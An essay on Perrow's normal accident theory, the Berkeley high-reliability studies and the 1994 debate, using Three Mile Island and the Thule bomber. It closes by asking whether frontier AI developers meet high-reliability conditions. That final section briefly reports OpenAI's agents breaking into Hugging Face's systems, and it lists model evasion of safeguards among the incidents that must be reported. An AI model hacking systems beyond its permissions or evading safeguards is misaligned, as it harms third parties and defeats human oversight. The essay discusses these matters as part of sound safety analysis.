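# La Porte and Rochlin's 1994 rejoinder to Perrow, and whether AI developers can be high-reliability organizations

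## Perrow's theory of normal accidents and the Berkeley field studies

The political scientist Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, a physicist who had turned to the study of technology and policy, published "A Rejoinder to Perrow" in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* in 1994. It answered Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist whose 1984 book *Normal Accidents* argued that serious accidents are inevitable in certain technologies, however well people run them. La Porte and Rochlin belonged to a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that had spent years watching air traffic controllers, aircraft carrier crews and power company staff do hazardous work with very few accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan prompted the exchange with a 1993 book on nuclear weapons that set the two bodies of work against each other.

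### Complexity, coupling and control

The theory began with a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recalled that he usually explained what organizations do in terms of power, but quickly decided that power could not account for the accident and turned to the structure of the plant instead.

Perrow's 2001 encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies all fail sometimes, so engineers add backups, buffers and alarms. These safeguards handle single failures well. But two or more failures, each perhaps trivial, can interact in a way that nobody foresaw or trained for, and spread before anyone can stop them. Perrow called this a normal accident, or system accident. A *Book Review* of *Normal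 Accidents* from a university course quotes his comparison with dying, which is normal for us, "but we only do it once." A normal accident may likewise be very rare.

Two properties make a system prone to these accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. Closely packed equipment, feedback loops, components that serve several functions, and instruments that measure a process only indirectly all add to it. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense. An assembly line is what Perrow called linear, because a stoppage in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end. The second property is tight coupling, which means that a disturbance in one part spreads quickly, with little slack or time to intervene. Steps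 cannot be delayed or reordered, and only one method will reach the goal. Designers have to build in any buffer beforehand, because operators will have little chance to improvise one.

Perrow plotted technologies on a chart with these properties as its axes. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so when part of it fails, people understand what happened even if they can't do anything about it. A university is complex but loosely coupled: someone can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. Nuclear plants and chemical plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow expected normal accidents in that corner of the chart. Technologies can also move across the chart. He noted that air traffic control had become less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes became feasible. Air traffic control was one of the Berkeley group's main cases,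 and a good record in a system whose coupling engineers have already loosened is weaker evidence against Perrow than the same record in a reactor.

Perrow argued that good management could not make up for a dangerous design because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central command, since events move fast and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. But complexity requires local discretion, since only the operators closest to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a system to be centralized and decentralized at the same time. He found that risky systems usually erred toward centralization, which designers and managers prefer anyway, and he saw no clear way out except massive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient.

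Perrow therefore concluded that society should abandon, sharply scale back, or redesign any complex and tightly coupled system that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas of land. A redesign would make the system more linear and more loosely coupled. He put existing nuclear power plants among the systems to abandon, and in 1984 he expected a major nuclear accident within a decade.

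Chernobyl followed two years later, but Perrow did not count it, Fukushima, the Bhopal gas leak or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as normal accidents. He blamed each on avoidable failures by managers and others, which complexity and coupling made worse. He reserved the term for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system still fails. This strict definition leaves the theory with few confirming cases and makes it hard to refute, because a long run without accidents is compatible with an accident being inevitable but rare.

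### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. These pumps were part of the secondary circuit, which carries heat away from the water that cools the core. In Perrow's account, as the *Book Review* relays it, the probable cause was about a cup of water that had leaked from a seal and produced a false control signal. Emergency pumps started as intended, but workers had closed the valves in front of them during maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have shown this. Pressure rose in the circuit that cools the core, and a relief valve opened to release it but then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, because the light registered the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position.

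All four failures happened within thirteen seconds. Perrow's view was that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains why the operators' next actions made matters worse. No instrument measured the water level around the core, since the vessel was always full in normal operation. The staff inferred the level from a connected tank, the pressurizer, where the reading was high. To keep that tank from filling completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water, as their training required. They also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. Meanwhile, cooling water was escaping through the stuck valve, which stayed open for 140 minutes. The core overheated, and more than half of it melted. Perrow credited someone who arrived about two hours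 into the accident with the insight that saved the rest.

The fuel's hot metal cladding had also reacted with water to produce hydrogen, which the designers had not conceived of. The hydrogen exploded 33 hours into the accident, producing about half the pressure the containment building was designed to withstand, and the building held. The NRC puts the average dose to the roughly two million people in the area at about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable health effects.

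The accident illustrates each part of the argument. The closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light were largely unrelated until they combined, and their combined effects developed faster than the people involved could understand them. The operators were following a rule written for a different emergency.

Three Mile Island is a less clear example of a normal accident than its place in the theory suggests. Three of the four failures had happened before, and Perrow himself wrote that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. That fits poorly with his later definition of a normal accident, under which everyone is trying hard. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, a 2011 review by the sociologist Mathilde Bourrier, reports that the accident researcher Andrew Hopkins concluded that Three Mile Island was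 not a normal accident, and doubted that any accident could be one. Perrow's reply to the point about effort was that a diligent company would eventually have had such an accident too. Three Mile Island could not test that, because its operator was not diligent. The Berkeley group looked for organizations that did try hard.

### The Berkeley cases and their records

The project began in the mid-1980s. La Porte, a former Marine Corps attack pilot, and Rochlin worked with Karlene Roberts of Berkeley's business school and Paul Schulman, a scholar of public administration. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) wrote that Perrow's idea of normal accidents seemed well grounded in experience and theory, and then asked how a small number of organizations managed to avoid them. The group came to call these high-reliability organizations, meaning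 organizations that must run a hazardous technology without serious failure and almost always do. Rochlin later added that such an organization must also keep up its output, so it cannot make itself safer by doing less, and that it avoids learning by trial and error for fear that "the first error will be the last trial."

The group first chose three organizations: the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, the power grid operations of California's Pacific Gas and Electric Company, and a US Navy carrier group with two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*. They later added Pacific Gas and Electric's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. Bourrier explains that the researchers chose organizations that, to their knowledge, met or surpassed society's demands, and that they decided which ones counted as highly reliable before the fieldwork began.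 They never intended to test a large sample to see which organizations qualified, and they never considered NASA a high-reliability organization.

On the carriers, three senior researchers went to sea at intervals over three years, for five to ten days at a time. They deliberately spread out, so that one might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and the third learned in the ship's tower how to launch and recover aircraft. When the pace allowed, they typed up field notes every few hours. The study had begun with interviews and surveys, but in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a later retrospective, Roberts recalled that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value when nobody yet knew the right questions. The researchers came to do much of their work by observation. Bourrier, who admires the project, notes that the group published few details of its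 methods.

La Porte and Paula Consolini gave the best-known figures in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991):

| Activity | Volume, as published in 1991 | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | Over 75 million aircraft handlings a year | No midair collision between aircraft under positive radar control |
| Carrier landings | Over 16,000 arrested landings in a typical six-month deployment | No deck accident |
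| Moving aircraft on a carrier's deck | About 7,000 moves for each contact | One aircraft touches another about once in 7,000 moves |

"Positive radar control" means controllers can see each aircraft on radar and direct it. In an arrested landing, a hook on the aircraft catches a cable stretched across the deck. The number of landings is uncertain, since Rochlin and colleagues had put a typical deployment at eight to ten thousand landings over six to eight months.

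A run without accidents also sets only an upper limit on the accident rate. By a common rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no accident, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. For a year of air traffic control, that limit is about one in 25 million handlings, which is very strong evidence of reliability. For a single carrier deployment, it is only about one in 5,000 landings. The stronger evidence for carriers comes from longer records. Berkeley researchers were aboard the *Enterprise* in April 1987, the month of its 250,000th arrested landing. By that landing, the crew had set the arresting gear about a million times without a recorded setting error that caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced petty officers told the researchers that the whole US fleet had made perhaps six or seven serious errors of this kind in twenty years.

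### How the work was organized

The finding about authority bears most directly on Perrow's theory. La Porte and Consolini described organizations that changed how they made decisions as conditions changed. In routine periods, people followed rank and standard procedure. When the pace rose, decisions passed to whoever had the relevant skill, regardless of rank. In known emergencies, people performed duties that everyone had rehearsed. Rochlin and colleagues found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the obligation to halt flight operations on seeing a danger. Superiors might review the decision afterward, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulated one who was right. Officers planned the next day's flights through continual argument among units, and appealed to a superior only in the rare cases when they could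 not agree.

This partly answers Perrow's dilemma, because an organization that can switch between centralization and decentralization does not need both at once. But people have to recognize that conditions have changed before they can switch, and at Three Mile Island the staff did not recognize for more than two hours that the reactor was losing its coolant. The carrier studies show switching in conditions that crews had met many times before, and contain much less about emergencies that nobody can identify.

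The group also found overlapping checks almost everywhere, a form of redundancy, which means having backup parts, people or checks that can catch a failure of the first. Before each landing, crews in separate compartments set four arresting engines by hand for the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. Two other stations repeated the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening on the communications net. Experienced listeners paid little attention to the words but reacted at once to anything that broke the expected pattern. The Navy did not document errors that someone caught and corrected, so the researchers could not count how often the checks worked.

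Training was continuous, partly because nearly the entire crew turned over about every forty months and the officers also rotated. Rochlin and colleagues expected this turnover to be a weakness but came to see it as a source of strength, because almost everyone aboard was both teaching and learning, and newcomers questioned habits that a settled workforce would have stopped noticing. Long-serving chief petty officers carried knowledge from ship to ship, much of it unwritten. The group also found that these organizations rewarded people for reporting errors, including their own, where an ordinary employer might have disciplined them.

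The researchers contrasted high-reliability organizations with failure-tolerant ones, which can learn by trial and error because the lessons are worth more than the harm their failures do. Most organization theory came from studying the failure-tolerant kind. High-reliability organizations differ in three ways. They run tightly coupled operations, so an error in one place quickly affects the rest. They work under strong outside pressure not to fail, from regulators, passengers, customers or the public. And they have abundant resources, enough to pay for spare capacity, long training and several people watching the same dial. Bourrier regards the outside pressure as the core of the original definition and complains that later writers forgot it and treated the list of internal practices alone as a recipe for excellence.

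The carrier study contains a small natural test of the point about resources. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's pre-deployment training, which pushed the remaining training into a demanding exercise at sea. Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to crew and equipment. They add in a note that the *Enterprise* had recently run aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, and that this may have been partly because a difficult exercise combined what were usually two. So one of the two ships in the study had a serious navigational accident during the project. The group had chosen to study flight operations, and Roberts later acknowledged that the subunits it examined did not necessarily represent the whole organization.

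Many readers now meet this research through a list of five traits, which came later. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld published it in 1999, more than a decade after the fieldwork began, and The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability* describes their paper as a move from structure to cognition, from how an organization is arranged to what its people notice and do. Ellis, in *Weick’s understanding of mindfulness*, gives the traits under these names:

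- Preoccupation with failure: people treat small lapses as signs of possible larger trouble.
- Reluctance to simplify interpretations: they distrust the first tidy explanation.
- Sensitivity to operations: they keep track of what is actually happening on the front line.
- Commitment to resilience: they prepare to contain and recover from the errors they fail to prevent.
- Deference to expertise: decisions go to the person who knows most, regardless of rank. Roberts's volume calls this trait flexible decision structures.

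### What the choice of cases allows

The field studies establish that some organizations have run dangerous, fast-moving operations for years at these error rates, which a reader of Perrow could reasonably have doubted before. They also describe ordinary days in detail, which accident reports rarely do.

The Berkeley field studies cannot show that the practices caused the records. The group picked its cases for their performance and had no comparison group, and Roberts concedes that most research in the field still "selects on the dependent variable", choosing organizations by the outcome it is meant to explain. Carriers with worse records might have had the same cross-checks and constant training, but nobody looked. Perrow made the same complaint in reverse about accident investigators, who find conditions A and B after a disaster and blame them without visiting the plants that had A and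 B and no accident. His own theory, which he built largely from accidents, is open to the same criticism.

Better equipment is a rival explanation. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. In the postwar decades, before the Berkeley researchers arrived, the fleet adopted angled flight decks, a lens system to guide landing pilots, and radar control of approaches. Roberts writes that the researchers knew little about the histories of the organizations they studied and probably could not tell which practices still served a purpose. She illustrates this with an apocryphal story about an army gun crew on the eve of the Second World War. One soldier stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched, and a veteran of the previous war explained that the stance was for holding horses, which the crew no longer had.

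The same gap makes it hard to say whether another organization could copy the practices and get the same results. Each organization took many years to reach the level that the researchers saw, and on the carriers much of the necessary knowledge existed only in the crews. The founders did not promise that others could repeat the results. Rochlin wrote in 1996 that "making things work better was not the reason for our being there," and the group declined to issue recommendations.

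## The 1994 exchange between Sagan, Perrow, La Porte and Rochlin

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was the first to present Perrow's work and the Berkeley group's as rival theories. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, credits Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* with starting the debate and with labeling the Berkeley researchers "optimistic" and Perrow "pessimistic". There had been some friction earlier. Roberts wrote in 1988 that Perrow, a sociologist, looked at organizations as an engineer would. But according to Bourrier, Perrow and La Porte had both served on the special commission that President Carter requested after Three Mile Island.

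Sagan compared the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons, which he reconstructed from government archives. Nuclear weapons looked like a success for the optimists. No American weapon had produced a nuclear explosion by accident, and no false alarm had started a war. If Perrow's kind of trouble turned up even there, it would count strongly in his favor. Sagan drew up a list of opposed propositions, including these:

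| Question | The optimists, in Sagan's version | Perrow, in Sagan's version |
|---|---|---|
| Can good organization prevent serious accidents? | Yes | Not in complex, tightly coupled systems |
| Where does safety rank? | Leaders put it first | It competes with other goals |
| What does redundancy do? | It makes the system safer | It adds complexity, hides faults and encourages risk-taking |
| Do organizations learn from their errors? | Yes, by trial and error and by simulation | Blame and secrecy distort the lessons |

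The entry on learning does not describe the Berkeley group well. The group thought the organizations it studied could not safely rely on trial and error. Bourrier notes that the group resisted the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who had defended trial and error as the best way to manage risk. Wildavsky was one of several authors Sagan had combined into his optimistic school.

Sagan concluded that the archives supported Perrow. In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he wrote that the organizations in charge had performed worse than people knew, but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected." He attributed the problems to inherent limits on how safe any organization can be, not to military incompetence.

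### The bomber over Thule

Sagan devoted a chapter to the radar station at Thule, in northwest Greenland, which watched for Soviet missiles heading to North America. If the station went silent, American commanders would need to know whether its equipment had failed or a Soviet strike had destroyed it. Military.com's *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026) describes how the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, kept a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs circling 35,000 feet above the base so that its crew could look down and report.

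According to Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, which followed Sagan's book where accounts differed, the bomber was one of three links between Thule and the North American air defense headquarters. The others were direct radio and a "bomb alarm", whose display was normally green, turned yellow if a sensor lost contact, and turned red if the sensors detected the flash of a nuclear explosion.

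This arrangement worked well in November 1961. Every line between the Strategic Air Command and the air defense headquarters went dead at once, and bomber crews across the United States started their engines. The lines were supposed to be independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The crew of the B-52 near Thule contacted the radar station by radio and reported that no attack had taken place.

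On January 21, 1968, foam cushions that a crew member had placed over a heating vent caught fire. The crew bailed out over the base before they had time to contact their headquarters, and six of the seven survived. A document from that March in the National Security Archive's *Thule Crash Cleanup Operations* (1968) records that the empty plane then made a U-turn, for unknown reasons, and hit the ice about 7.5 miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered radioactive material. They didn't set off a nuclear explosion, but Phillips writes that nobody could guarantee at the time that they wouldn't.

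A nuclear explosion would have produced these signals:

| Event | Direct radio | Bomb alarm | Bomber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure at the base | Silent | Green or yellow | Reports that the base is intact |
| Soviet strike on the base and the bomber | Silent | Red | Silent |
| Accidental nuclear explosion of the bomber's own weapons near the base | Silent | Red | Silent |

The Air Force had stationed the bomber there to help distinguish an accident from an attack, but an accident involving the bomber could itself have looked exactly like an attack. Officials in Washington would have been slow to suspect an accident, because the map of bomber routes the president had approved showed no flight near Thule. The United States ended its airborne alert the next day, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

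The case shows that a backup can create a danger of its own, but not that war was likely. Commanders could still have asked why the Thule radar had reported no missiles before it went silent, and could have consulted the early-warning stations in Alaska and England. The danger also depended on the aircraft being armed. An unarmed aircraft could have watched the base just as well, and its crash would not have triggered the bomb alarm.

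### The dispute over redundancy

The case for redundancy rests on simple arithmetic. If three links each fail on one day in a thousand, independently of one another, all three will fail together on one day in a billion. But if a shared cause, like the motor in Colorado, disables all three on one day in 100,000, total failure is about ten thousand times more likely than that, and a fourth link exposed to the same cause would hardly help.

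Backups can also change what people do. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her coauthors give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger* in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). The shuttle's booster joints had a second rubber seal behind the first. Managers' confidence that the second would hold if the first failed contributed to their decision to launch in cold weather, and both seals failed. Sagan applies the same reasoning to guards at nuclear sites in *Problem of Redundancy Problem*. An extra guard may be an insider who helps thieves, each guard may assume that another is watching, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

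The Berkeley group answered with the example of an aircraft carrier's flight deck, where several people check each setting of the arresting gear. Leveson and colleagues think that both sides are right, but about different systems. Redundancy protects against random failures of single parts or people, which were the kind of error the carrier crews were catching. It doesn't protect against a mistake in the design, because every copy shares the mistake. Leveson and colleagues also fault both schools for treating redundancy as the main route to safety, when engineers can more cheaply and effectively remove a hazard, simplify a system or loosen its coupling.

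This is the most useful way to settle the point because an engineer can apply it before adding a backup, by asking whether the likely failures are independent and whether the backup introduces a hazard of its own. A bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs introduces one, while a petty officer repeating a setting aloud does not.

### The four papers of 1994

The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published its symposium on Sagan's book in 1994. La Porte opened it with "A Strawman Speaks Up", accusing Sagan in the title of attacking a position nobody held. Perrow followed with "The Limits of Safety: The Enhancement of a Theory of Accidents", in which he welcomed Sagan's book as an addition to his own theory. La Porte and Rochlin then wrote "A Rejoinder to Perrow", and Sagan closed with "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability".

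Later writers report little of the joint rejoinder. Bourrier cites La Porte's comment and Perrow's article by page, but reports no argument from the rejoinder. The Berkeley group's answers that she and others report come from La Porte's solo comment and the group's other writings, and the joint rejoinder may contain different arguments.

La Porte denied that the theories competed. Bourrier reports that La Porte described the Berkeley research as a follow-up to Perrow's work, and that Perrow rejected the idea that it could have grown out of his theory. La Porte had a fair case, because Perrow asked which systems are bound to have accidents, while the Berkeley group asked how certain organizations have so few. Both could be right, since a good crew may long delay an accident that is certain to happen eventually. Rochlin had worried that the name "high-reliability organization" implied some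 absolute standard of performance, and suggested "reliability-seeking" instead.

The theories do conflict once someone has to decide whether to keep a dangerous technology. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power plants. A reader impressed by the Berkeley group's findings might favor keeping the plants and spending more on training and oversight. The group did not recommend this, but Perrow had reason to expect that others would draw that conclusion from its work.

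Sagan himself brought in politics, an approach he set out in another 1994 article, which he later revised for *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He argued that organizations have limited ability to calculate and coordinate, and that they consist of competing units that pursue their own interests. The Thule flights illustrate this. In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed ending the airborne alert because the radar network was fully working and missiles had made the bombers redundant. The Strategic Air Command and the Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted, and the two sides compromised on four bombers a day. The command kept using one of the four to watch Thule without telling the civilian authorities.

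Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that adding interest groups and power to Perrow's theory replaces it instead of expanding it. If a bureaucratic struggle kept an armed bomber over Thule, a different outcome would have removed the danger, so the accident was not inevitable in Perrow's sense.

### Whether the researchers were too close

Perrow also questioned the Berkeley researchers' objectivity. He suspected them of "going native", meaning that they had spent so long with their subjects that they had come to share the subjects' view of themselves. The charge is plausible on its face because the researchers depended on the organizations for access and admired what they saw.

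Bourrier's article reports no direct reply from the group. Roberts explained in 1988 that the team had spread out around the ship to reduce individual bias, but spreading out doesn't guard against an enthusiasm that all the observers shared. Their closeness could not have produced the accident records, which are the more surprising part of the findings. It matters more for the explanation of those records, because readers have to trust the observers' judgment about which habits were important.

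Perrow and Sagan worked mainly from documents written after something had gone wrong. These documents are biased too. People write them about failures, so a historian who uses nothing else will miss many of the occasions when a check worked.

### Whether the cases were complex and tightly coupled

A safe organization is a counterexample to Perrow's theory only if its technology is both complex and tightly coupled. Leveson and colleagues argue that the best-known Berkeley cases were neither. Engineers designed air traffic control to be loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors that hardly interact, restricted the handoffs between them, and kept enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime could delay landings or divert planes.

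They reinterpret the sailor's authority to stop flight operations in the same way. The sailor could only halt operations, which was almost always safe, and did not need to understand the whole system to do so. At a busy airport, by contrast, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of a plane taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot's decision is sound given what the pilot can see, but only someone who can see the whole airport can remove the danger.

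The Berkeley researchers' own description supports the criticism. La Porte and Consolini had written that these organizations worked with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations." Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that a system its operators understand almost completely is not interactively complex by Perrow's definition. They conclude that the safety of simple, loosely coupled systems supports Perrow. They contrast these cases with the space shuttle, which had just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it and at any time flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems.

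Both critiques leave out Diablo Canyon, the nuclear plant that the Berkeley group added later. Perrow put nuclear plants squarely in the dangerous corner of his chart, so Diablo Canyon was the group's best candidate for a real counterexample. But its two reactors started up only in the mid-1980s, and by the end of 1994 they had run for fewer than twenty reactor-years combined. By the rule of thumb for accident-free runs, that record rules out only accident rates above roughly one in six per reactor-year, which is higher than even a pessimist would have expected.

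Leveson and colleagues are equally critical of Perrow's chart. He placed whole industries on it, although two plants in the same industry can have very different designs. He also admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often each system had accidents, and that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity." If he placed air traffic control on the chart based on its safety, that safety cannot also be evidence for the theory.

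Some of their other evidence against the chart is weaker. They point out that refineries and chemical plants have many accidents, although Perrow put manufacturing in the safest corner. But he grouped chemical plants with nuclear plants. They also cite mining, which is dangerous but ranks fairly low on the chart. Perrow was trying to predict accidents in which failures interact, so a high total number of mining accidents does not contradict his prediction.

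### Later attempts to settle the matter

Many later articles took one side or tried to reconcile the two. Jos Rijpma's "Complexity, Tight-Coupling and Reliability" (1997) examined how the practices of high-reliability organizations affect the properties that worried Perrow. The same practice can both help and hurt. An additional check, for example, may catch an error but also make the system harder to understand. By 2003 Rijpma had lost patience with the debate, and he titled a second article "From Deadlock to Dead End".

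Hopkins argued that Perrow's theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too vague to establish what it covers, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. The first objection matters in practice because if most disasters have ordinary causes, such as neglected maintenance or ignored warnings, then better management can prevent most disasters, even if Perrow is right about the rest.

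In 2009 Samir Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia proposed a synthesis of the two theories in the journal *Human Relations*. They argued that the theories seem to diverge because they address accidents at different points in time. They acknowledged that this did not solve a deeper problem, that neither theory was falsifiable. Perrow replied with "What's Needed Is Application, Not Reconciliation".

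Leveson and colleagues thought both schools had confused reliability with safety. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbors, and it can be safe while producing nothing.

Their clearest example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief spurious signal, as expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. Every part had worked, and a second copy of the software would also have shut down the engines. A crew that followed every procedure could have built and launched the same spacecraft.

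The distinction weakens both theories. Perrow defined accidents as beginning with failures, which leaves out cases like the lander. The Berkeley researchers studied people who carried out known tasks with very few errors, but a low error rate is less reassuring when the main danger is that the task itself is based on a mistake. The distinction does less damage to the carrier findings than Leveson and colleagues suggest, because performing the task correctly on a flight deck is nearly the same as avoiding a crash.

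### Whether any observation could decide

An accident-free record could in principle favor one school over the other, but it would have to be very long. Neither theory gives accident rates for a well-run plant, so the rates used here are invented. Suppose that Perrow's theory implied one serious accident per 1,000 reactor-years at such a plant, and that high-reliability practices reduced this to one per 10,000. After *n* accident-free reactor-years, the evidence would favor the lower rate by a factor of *e*<sup>0.0009*n*</sup>. Reaching a factor of 20 would take about 3,300 reactor-years, or more than 1,600 years at a plant with two reactors.

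Accidents do not settle the question either. After a disaster, Perrow could blame careless managers and decline to call it a normal accident, while a defender of the Berkeley view could say that the organization had never been highly reliable. Roberts's test for high reliability makes the defender's argument easy. She counted an organization as highly reliable if it had avoided catastrophe on tens of thousands of occasions when it could have failed. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous operation still in business would pass.

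Comparisons would be more informative than either kind of record. Engineers could rate the complexity and coupling of particular designs without knowing their accident histories, which would remove the circularity that Perrow acknowledged. Researchers could also compare organizations that run similar technology in different ways. Bourrier made a similar comparison of four nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon. She found that workers often departed informally from the rules at some plants and rarely did at others, and she traced the difference to how each plant was organized. Her study shows that organization affects behavior even when the technology is similar, though she did not measure accidents.

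Near misses are another possible source of evidence, and they are much more common than disasters. Leveson and colleagues complain that readers can take Sagan's collection either as a story of luck or as a story of robust defenses. We can tell which by asking what stopped each event. In 1961, a backup worked. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing a fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and a wrongly wired alarm at a Wisconsin airfield sent nuclear-armed interceptors toward the runway. Someone telephoned Duluth and learned of the mistake, and a car raced out to stop the planes. The Berkeley group would have recognized this quick thinking by people on the spot. At Thule in 1968, nothing in the warning system would have prevented it from falsely reporting a nuclear explosion as an attack. It gave no such report because the bombs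 did not produce a nuclear explosion.

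## Whether frontier AI developers meet the conditions of high reliability

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. None has existed long enough to build up the kind of record that led the Berkeley group to choose its cases. It is still possible to compare the conditions they work under:

| Condition | Carriers and air traffic control | Frontier AI developers |
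|---|---|---|
| A well-understood core technology | Nearly full technical knowledge | No complete account of how a model works |
| Avoiding failure outranks output | The lowest-ranking sailor can halt flights | Some leaders endorse it, but rivals are racing |
| Outside overseers who can punish failure | Long-established | New, and reliant on what developers disclose |
| Money and time to spare | Both | Plenty of money, little time |
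| A stable task, repeated often | Thousands of similar landings | Each new model differs from the last |
| Known signs of danger | Mostly clear | Clear for some actions, unclear for much else |

### Knowledge, priorities and time

Engineers know exactly how they train a model but much less about what it has learned, and so about what it will do in untested situations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult to produce. His team had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

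Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people exaggerate how new this problem is. Engineers have long worked with software that surprised them, and they don't need to understand every component to study how a whole system of people, programs and incentives might reach a harmful state. That method requires them to list the harmful states in advance, which is harder for a general-purpose model than for a component with one job.

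It is hard to judge from outside whether developers put avoiding failure ahead of output. Conley (2026) reported in *‘Hit the Brakes’* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September 2026 arguing that companies must pace "the rate of capabilities advancement". The essay suggests real concern at the top of one company, but also that Amodei doubted any company would slow down enough alone. Pressure to produce doesn't rule out high reliability, since the organizations the Berkeley researchers studied also had to keep up their output. But a developer's equivalent of the sailor who can halt flights would be someone who could block a release without being overruled by the executives responsible for shipping it.

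Money is the easiest condition to meet. *The Superintelligence Racket* (2026), an essay by Alberto Toscano reposted by nuclear-news, reports that Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Toscano adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown that it can reliably make a profit, so much of this wealth depends on investors who expect fast growth. Developers with such investors can pay several people to monitor the same thing, but can't easily fund a six-month delay.

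Developers repeat some tasks often enough to practice them, such as running standard tests, installing updates and responding to security alerts. Deciding whether a more capable model is safe to release is rarer and changes each time. The Berkeley group studied people who landed aircraft, and this decision is more like designing a new aircraft.

Signs of danger also vary in how easy they are to interpret. A model that enters a computer without permission has plainly done something wrong, but an odd answer in a test is harder to judge. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, contrast this ambiguity with the erosion of the space shuttle's rubber seals, which engineers could inspect and measure. They concede that nobody can always tell a worrying anomaly from normal behavior in AI.

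### Overseers and incident-reporting law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

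Under the statute, whose text CounselStack reproduces, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the incidents that count:

- tampering with a model that causes serious harm
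- a catastrophic risk that materializes
- loss of control of a model that results in injury or major property damage
- a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards

Most of these require harm to have happened already, which leaves out many of the near misses that high-reliability organizations learn from. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

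Other developers learn little from the reports that do arrive. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain them through records requests, that companies can have trade secrets redacted even from legislators' copies, and that the state's summary reports begin only in 2027. Barkett and colleagues instead recommend the approach of the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects anonymous reports without assigning fault and uses them to identify systemic lessons.

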